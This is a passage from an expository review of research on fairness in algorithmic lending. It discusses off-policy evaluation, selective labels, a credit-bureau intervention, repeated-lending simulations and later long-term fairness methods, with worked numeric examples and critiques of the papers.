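The random flips matter more than the choice of estimator. Without them, pᵢ is zero for every low-score applicant whom the new policy would lend to, so the doubly robust estimator has no borrowers among them to reweight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) makes the same point about recommender systems, where reweighting can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the curve above the cutoff continues below it.

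Real loan records can lack most of the outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made to LendingClub, an online lender, in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected the other applications, so nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. For rejected applicants, the files give a credit score and the amount requested, but for borrowers they give the midpoint of a score range and an amount that the lender may have reduced. Matching people by score is therefore less exact than the lending graph suggests.

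A bank could create overlap by flipping a tenth of all its decisions, but this is expensive. In the invented disadvantaged group, the maximum profit policy earns 0.1 units per member. With the flips, it earns 0.09 from the top tier but loses 0.015 on the middle and 0.075 on the bottom, leaving no profit. The group's average score gain also drops from 10.5 points to 7.8.

Randomizing more selectively costs less. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how a firm should randomize its decisions when it plans to use the data to evaluate other policies. They find that choosing high-reward actions more often makes the estimates less noisy but can leave too little data on other actions the new policy might take. If the bank is only considering loans to the middle tier, for instance, it could lend to a random tenth of that tier and leave all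 other decisions unchanged, which would cost 0.015 units per member instead of 0.1.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, simulate a similar approach. Their bank lends to some applicants who fall between clear acceptance and clear rejection, and updates its model every quarter. They find that even this simple exploration can improve fairness measures without reducing the bank's gains. But they warn that two similar applicants may get different answers, which could breach non-discrimination law in some places, and that customers may not accept chance as a fair way to decide. The flips in Creager et al.'s simulation would be especially hard to defend, because the lender also refuses a tenth of the applicants above the cutoff.

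### Information that the records leave out

Suppose the bank did lend to 10 of the 100 low-score applicants, but loan officers picked the ones with secure jobs, and job security isn't recorded in the data. Eight repay and two default, so the bank breaks even on the 10 loans. The doubly robust estimator and a perfectly fitted regression then both predict a profit of zero per applicant if the bank lends to all 100. If half of the 100 would repay, the actual profit would be −1.5 per applicant.

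Without an assumption about how the officers chose, the data support only a range of estimates. Lending to everyone would lose 3.6 units per applicant if the other 90 applicants all defaulted, and gain 0.9 if they all repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same problem for measures of accuracy and fairness. When decision-makers see more than the records show, some of these measures can only be given as ranges. Single values require assumptions like those in the lending graph, namely strict overlap and that recorded variables explain who has a known outcome.

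Banks have long tried to infer how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. An earlier analysis had corrected for the missing outcomes by allowing acceptance to depend on default. The paper reproduces that correction and concludes that the data can't determine what it corrects for. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise a model's accuracy while collapsing its recall, the share of relevant cases it catches.

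### Later methods for unseen outcomes

Creager et al. estimate how well a policy would do, but they don't guarantee that it won't hurt anyone. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, that lets the user limit the probability of accepting a harmful model, for example to 5%. ELF uses past records of the delayed impact itself, such as a person's savings rate two years after a loan decision, so the user doesn't need to know how many points a default takes off a credit score. ELF chooses a candidate model on one part of the data, then reweights the other part to estimate the candidate's delayed impact. If the data don't give enough confidence that the impact meets the chosen standard, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

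This protection holds only if the old model made its decisions partly at random, with some chance of every decision the new model might make, so a strict cutoff rules out ELF too. The world must also stay the same between data collection and use, which Weber and colleagues note is a strong assumption when the impact takes years to observe.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, extend the problem to many rounds of decisions. They credit Creager et al. with using a causal estimator for selective labels, but note that the analysis covered changes over only one round. They also prove that a bank can't check equal opportunity from accepted applicants alone. All of them got loans, so the lending rate among repayers is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

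Their algorithm, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes and discourages policies that make accepted and rejected people too different to compare. In a simulated lending market, four algorithms without access to the missing outcomes had average equal opportunity gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF's gap was 0.03, slightly below the 0.05 of a comparison algorithm that had access to everyone's true outcome. But fairness reduced profit. Each lender started with 1,000 units, and SELLF finished with about 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the algorithm that only maximized profit. A version of SELLF that always rejected the least promising applicants, which violated the overlap assumption, still had a gap of only 0.05 and finished with about 1,326.

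Other researchers are building missing outcomes into their models. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) presents a lending simulator that produces no repayment record for refused applicants, so a learning algorithm, like a bank, can't see whether they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where a deployed model also changes people's later behaviour. In one of its examples, every accepted person has the same feature value and a good outcome. Retraining on only these people pushes the model's single parameter to its upper limit, because the records contain no outcomes that could count against a higher value.

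## Simulating a credit bureau's change and repeated lending

A modeller who knows every equation in a causal graph can evaluate a new policy without old loan records, by replacing any equation and simulating the result. Creager et al. assume here, as Liu et al. did, that all the equations are known, and they simulate two changes. The first alters how a credit bureau scores people, and the second feeds each round's new scores into the next round of lending.

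### A credit bureau that raises low scores

Creager et al. add a credit bureau to the original lending graph by splitting the credit score into two variables. X now stands for the applicant's underlying features, which determine the chance of repaying, and X̂ is the score the bureau computes from those features and gives the bank. If the bureau's equation is X̂ = X, the model works as before. Replacing that equation is a policy intervention on the bureau, which a modeller can combine with an intervention on the bank.

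The bureau in the experiment raises every score below 600 to 600. The paper prints this as min(X, 600), which would instead cap scores at 600, so a 720 would drop to 600 and a 540 would stay the same. Only max(X, 600) matches the text and fits the results. Under the printed equation, a bank with a cutoff below 600 would lend to exactly the same people as before, but Creager et al. find that outcomes change at those cutoffs. The workshop version has the same misprint.

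Once nobody scores below 600, any cutoff below 600 admits the whole group, whether it is 400 or 590. For example, a bank with a cutoff of 590 would refuse an applicant who scores 540 and has a 40% chance of repaying, but it makes the loan once that score rises to 600. On average, the applicant then loses 60 points (225 × 0.4 − 150) and the bank loses 2 units.

Suppose the top half of the invented disadvantaged group from the first section scores above 600 and the bottom half below 590. Before the bureau's change, a cutoff of 590 raised the group's average score by 12.75 points and cost the bank 0.05 units per member. After the change, the same cutoff lowers the average by 6 points and costs the bank 0.8 units per member.

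The simulation on real score distributions has a similar result. The disadvantaged group's average outcome worsens if the bank already sets that group's cutoff below 600, perhaps because of a fairness rule. At cutoffs above 600 nothing changes, because the bank still refuses everyone whose score went up. The bank in the off-policy experiment used a cutoff of 620, so the bureau's change wouldn't have affected its lending.

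The bureau's change also affects profit more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Creager et al. explain that each rule links the two groups' cutoffs differently, which affects how many people with raised scores get loans. More of them get loans under demographic parity, and they are unlikely to repay. Creager et al. call demographic parity the stricter rule, but this isn't quite right, since a policy can satisfy either rule and break the other.

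Their explanation seems to assume that the bank keeps the pairs of cutoffs it calculated from the old scores. If it recalculated them, a cutoff below 600 would mean lending to 100% of one group. Either rule would then require the bank to lend to almost everyone in the other group too, and the two rules would produce the same profit.

Creager et al. consider this intervention unlikely in practice because a bureau makes its money from accurate scores. They use it as a rough stand-in for action by any outside body that tries to help without looking at group membership. The workshop version mentions unreported experiments in which an algorithm learned a scoring rule for the bureau. The learned rule improved the disadvantaged group's expected score change even though the algorithm wasn't given the fairness rule the bank would follow. That would be a more useful result than the 600-point floor,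 but the ICML paper leaves such learning to future work.

### Lending over many rounds

In the second experiment, Creager et al. apply the equation for the new score repeatedly, once per round. An applicant at 640 who repays moves up to 715 and applies again. One who defaults drops to 490. If the cutoff stays at 620, the bank then refuses them in every later round, because a refusal leaves the score unchanged in this model. An applicant's group continues to matter because it affects lending and repayment in each round.

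Creager et al. then ask how much the long-run results depend on getting repayment right. The bank follows equal opportunity, and in the correct version each group has its own repayment curve. They introduce two errors, both based on a pooled curve that gives everyone with the same score the same chance of repaying:

- The bank uses the pooled curve to set its cutoffs, but people still repay according to their own group's curve.
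- The simulator uses the pooled curve to decide who repays.

The second of these errors changes the causal structure by removing the arrow from group to repayment, though the paper describes them as errors only in the equations. Repayment then depends on score alone, as in Liu and colleagues' theory, so the experiment partly measures how much the mismatch between their theory and their code matters.

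Profit barely moves under either error, while the groups' score changes drift further from the correct values, most of all under the second error. Creager et al. call the stability of profit surprising, but some of it is simple arithmetic. Suppose a quarter of the people at some score belong to the disadvantaged group, and that everyone at that score gets a loan:

| | Disadvantaged group | Other group | Everyone at this score |
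|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying, own curves | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Chance of repaying, pooled curve | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected score change, own curves | −15 | +30 | +18.75 |
| Expected score change, pooled curve | +18.75 | +18.75 | +18.75 |
| Bank's expected profit, own curves | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bank's expected profit, pooled curve | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The pooled curve overestimates repayment for one group and underestimates it for the other. These errors cancel in the bank's total, which adds the groups together, but not in the score changes, which are reported for each group separately. The cancellation is exact only at scores where both groups get loans, and only in the first round, before the simulated scores start to diverge from the correct ones.

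Profit and credit scores also have different units, so their errors aren't directly comparable. In the workshop version, the error axes run to 0.014 for profit and 20 points for score changes, over eight rounds. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and the borrower 75 points. Relative to these gains, the profit error is at most about 1.4% and the score error at most about 27%, so the profit error still appears to be smaller.

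The text doesn't make clear whether the score error is for a single round or accumulates over all eight. If it accumulates and the profit error doesn't, the 20-point error averages 2.5 points a round. That is 3.3% of the score gain from a repaid loan, only about twice the profit error.

If the finding holds, a bank that watches only its profit could use the wrong repayment curve for years without noticing. The workshop version concludes that accurate estimates of each group's repayment are important, and the methods for estimating unknown equations are meant to provide them.

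Eight rounds is also a long time to hold the other equations fixed. The credit data record defaults over 18 to 24 months, so if each round lasts that long, eight rounds take 12 to 16 years. Over that time, the economy might matter more than the bank's decisions, as Liu and colleagues suspected. A recession that cut everyone's chance of repaying by 0.1 would lower the expected score change from each loan by 22.5 points, more than the full height of the workshop plot. A modeller could add the economy to the graph as another cause of repayment, but Creager et al. don't.

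### Learning policies for the long term

The repeated simulation shows what a given policy does over time, but not how to find a good one. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) criticize Creager et al. for offering no method for achieving long-term fairness, and propose one that uses the same kind of graph.

Their measure is the effect of group membership on the final round's decision, counting only influence that passes through people's features and earlier decisions. A separate short-term measure covers the direct effect of group membership on each round's decision. Both measures involve changing a person's group, so objections to treating race as a cause apply here in a way they don't to Creager et al.'s policy comparisons.

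Training such a model is circular, because the model's decisions change the data it should learn from. Hu and Zhang train a first model, simulate the population it would produce, retrain on that population, and repeat until the model stops changing. They prove that this process converges if people's features don't respond too strongly to changes in the model.

They tested it on five rounds of simulated loans. A long-term gap of zero is perfectly fair:

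| Method | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 5 | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 0.725 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 0.814 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.692 |

The method nearly eliminates the gap but makes many more mistakes about who will repay. On a second data set, which starts from real Taiwanese credit card records, it ends with a gap of 0.003, compared with at least 0.295 for the other methods. Its accuracy there is 0.687, while the others all score above 0.8.

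Hu and Zhang conclude that static fairness rules may harm fairness in the long run. The simulation supports this for demographic parity, which ends with a larger gap than no rule, but equal opportunity does about as well as no rule. Part of the gap's growth is built into the simulation, which raises one group's financial status by 1.0 each round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. Training also uses the true update rule, which a real bank would have to estimate.

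Deng, Jiang and colleagues, in *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024), call the absence of this kind of built-in inequality "dynamics fairness". An environment has it if group membership has no direct effect on a person's reward or next state, once their current state and the decision are fixed. The lending model meets this condition when the groups share a pooled repayment curve, but not when each group has its own. In the example above, two borrowers with the same score and the same loan can expect score changes of −15 and +30 points because they belong to different groups.

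Deng and colleagues argue that a policy has to treat the groups differently to equalize their long-term well-being if the environment fails the test, but should keep different treatment to a minimum if it passes. The choice of repayment curve therefore determines whether their argument supports separate cutoffs.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, look at how much people gain over the whole process. A policy has "qualification gain parity" if the average total gain is the same for both groups. Lear and Zhang split any difference between the groups into three parts by comparing the policy with one that always refuses.

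Suppose, for example, that people without a loan gain 5 points a round if their score is above 600 and lose 5 if it is below. Someone at 560 gets a loan, repays it and moves to 635. In the next round the bank refuses them a loan, but they gain another 5 points because they are now above 600, for a total gain of 80 points.

- The direct effect is 80 points. The loan brought 75 points in a round when a refusal would have cost 5.
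- The indirect effect is 10 points. In the second round the person gained 5 points instead of losing 5, because the earlier loan had moved them above 600.
- The remaining −10 points are what would have happened with two refusals. Lear and Zhang call this part spurious, because the policy doesn't cause it.

In Liu and colleagues' model, being refused a loan doesn't change a person's circumstances, so the last two parts are zero and the whole gain is direct. The split is informative only in a model where people's circumstances also change without loans.

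Lear and Zhang connect the direct part to benefit fairness, an existing rule that people who would benefit equally from a loan should have the same chance of getting one. If the two groups pass through states with the same distribution of benefits, following this rule makes the direct difference zero. Otherwise, following the rule can conflict with eliminating the direct difference.

Lear and Zhang then train lending policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in a simulator, and penalize differences in gain. In three simulated loan markets, their policies produced smaller differences than three existing methods did. The version without the benefit rule earned fairly competitive profits, but adding the rule tended to reduce them. Lear and Zhang acknowledge that the smaller differences are unsurprising, since only their methods were trained to reduce them. Training also reduced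 the direct part more than the indirect part, a more informative result because it suggests that effects arriving through later rounds are harder to correct.

Parity in gains is a weak goal by itself. If two groups start at 640 and 600 and both gain 20 points, they are still 40 points apart. A policy that lowers both groups' scores by 20 points also achieves parity. Lear and Zhang address the first problem with a version that also counts the initial gap, and it brought the groups' distributions closer together than the existing methods did.

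### When a fairer policy is better for the bank

All of these methods treat fairness as a cost to the bank. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when that stops being true. They adapt Liu and colleagues' model so that a bank chooses its cutoffs on today's population, with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much fairness matters relative to the bank's own losses. Its loans then change people's scores, and the bank applies the same cutoffs to the changed population. A higher weight always increases the bank's losses at first, but it may not after the scores have changed.

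Their main result uses a Rawlsian measure of fairness, which looks only at the worse-off group, here the one with the higher refusal rate. If lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the bank's break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a state that costs the bank less than the state after a refusal, then very small fairness weights are never the best choice. Some higher weight is at least as good for both the bank and fairness on the changed population, and strictly better for one of them.

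With a profit of 1 from repayment and a loss of 4 from default, the bank breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose repayment raises the chance of repaying next time to 90%. The bank then expects to earn 0.5 on a second loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Since the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, making that loan adds 0.4 to the bank's expected profit in the second round. If the bank had refused the first application, it would have earned nothing in either round.

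Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores, with a loss five times the profit and a 50-point penalty for refusal, which Liu and colleagues' simulation didn't have. They varied how much a repaid loan raises a score:

| Score gain from repayment | Fairness weights below this are never best | Black applicants' cutoff at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
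| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants is about 655. The cutoff for white applicants doesn't change in any of the three cases.

The result is less general under egalitarian fairness, which aims for equal refusal rates and can achieve them by refusing more of the advantaged group. It then holds only if the bank gains more on one group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one. In the simulation with a 75-point gain, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. White applicants are the majority, so the bank's losses on them outweighed its gains, and it did best with no weight on fairness.

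The comparison also leaves out the bank's losses on the first round of loans. This hardly matters close to the break-even point, but it could matter for cutoffs as low as 550. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.5 units on average on the first loan. If repayment raises that chance to 85%, the second round is worth 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The analysis counts this as a gain, even though the bank loses an average of 0.325 over the two rounds. More rounds might recover this loss, but Valdrighi and colleagues leave those to future work.

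The bank's results can improve even when borrowers end up worse off. If the bank measures its performance by accuracy, refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, so refusing an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying is wrong 40% of the time. If the bank lends to that person and a default cuts their chance of repaying to 10%, refusing them next time is wrong only 10% of the time. The bank's measured accuracy rises because its loan left the applicant less likely to repay.

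Valdrighi and colleagues confirmed this in an extreme simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased from zero, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell, while the bank's accuracy and the fairness measure both improved. When they instead measured the bank's results by profits and losses on actual loans, no weight above zero improved those results.
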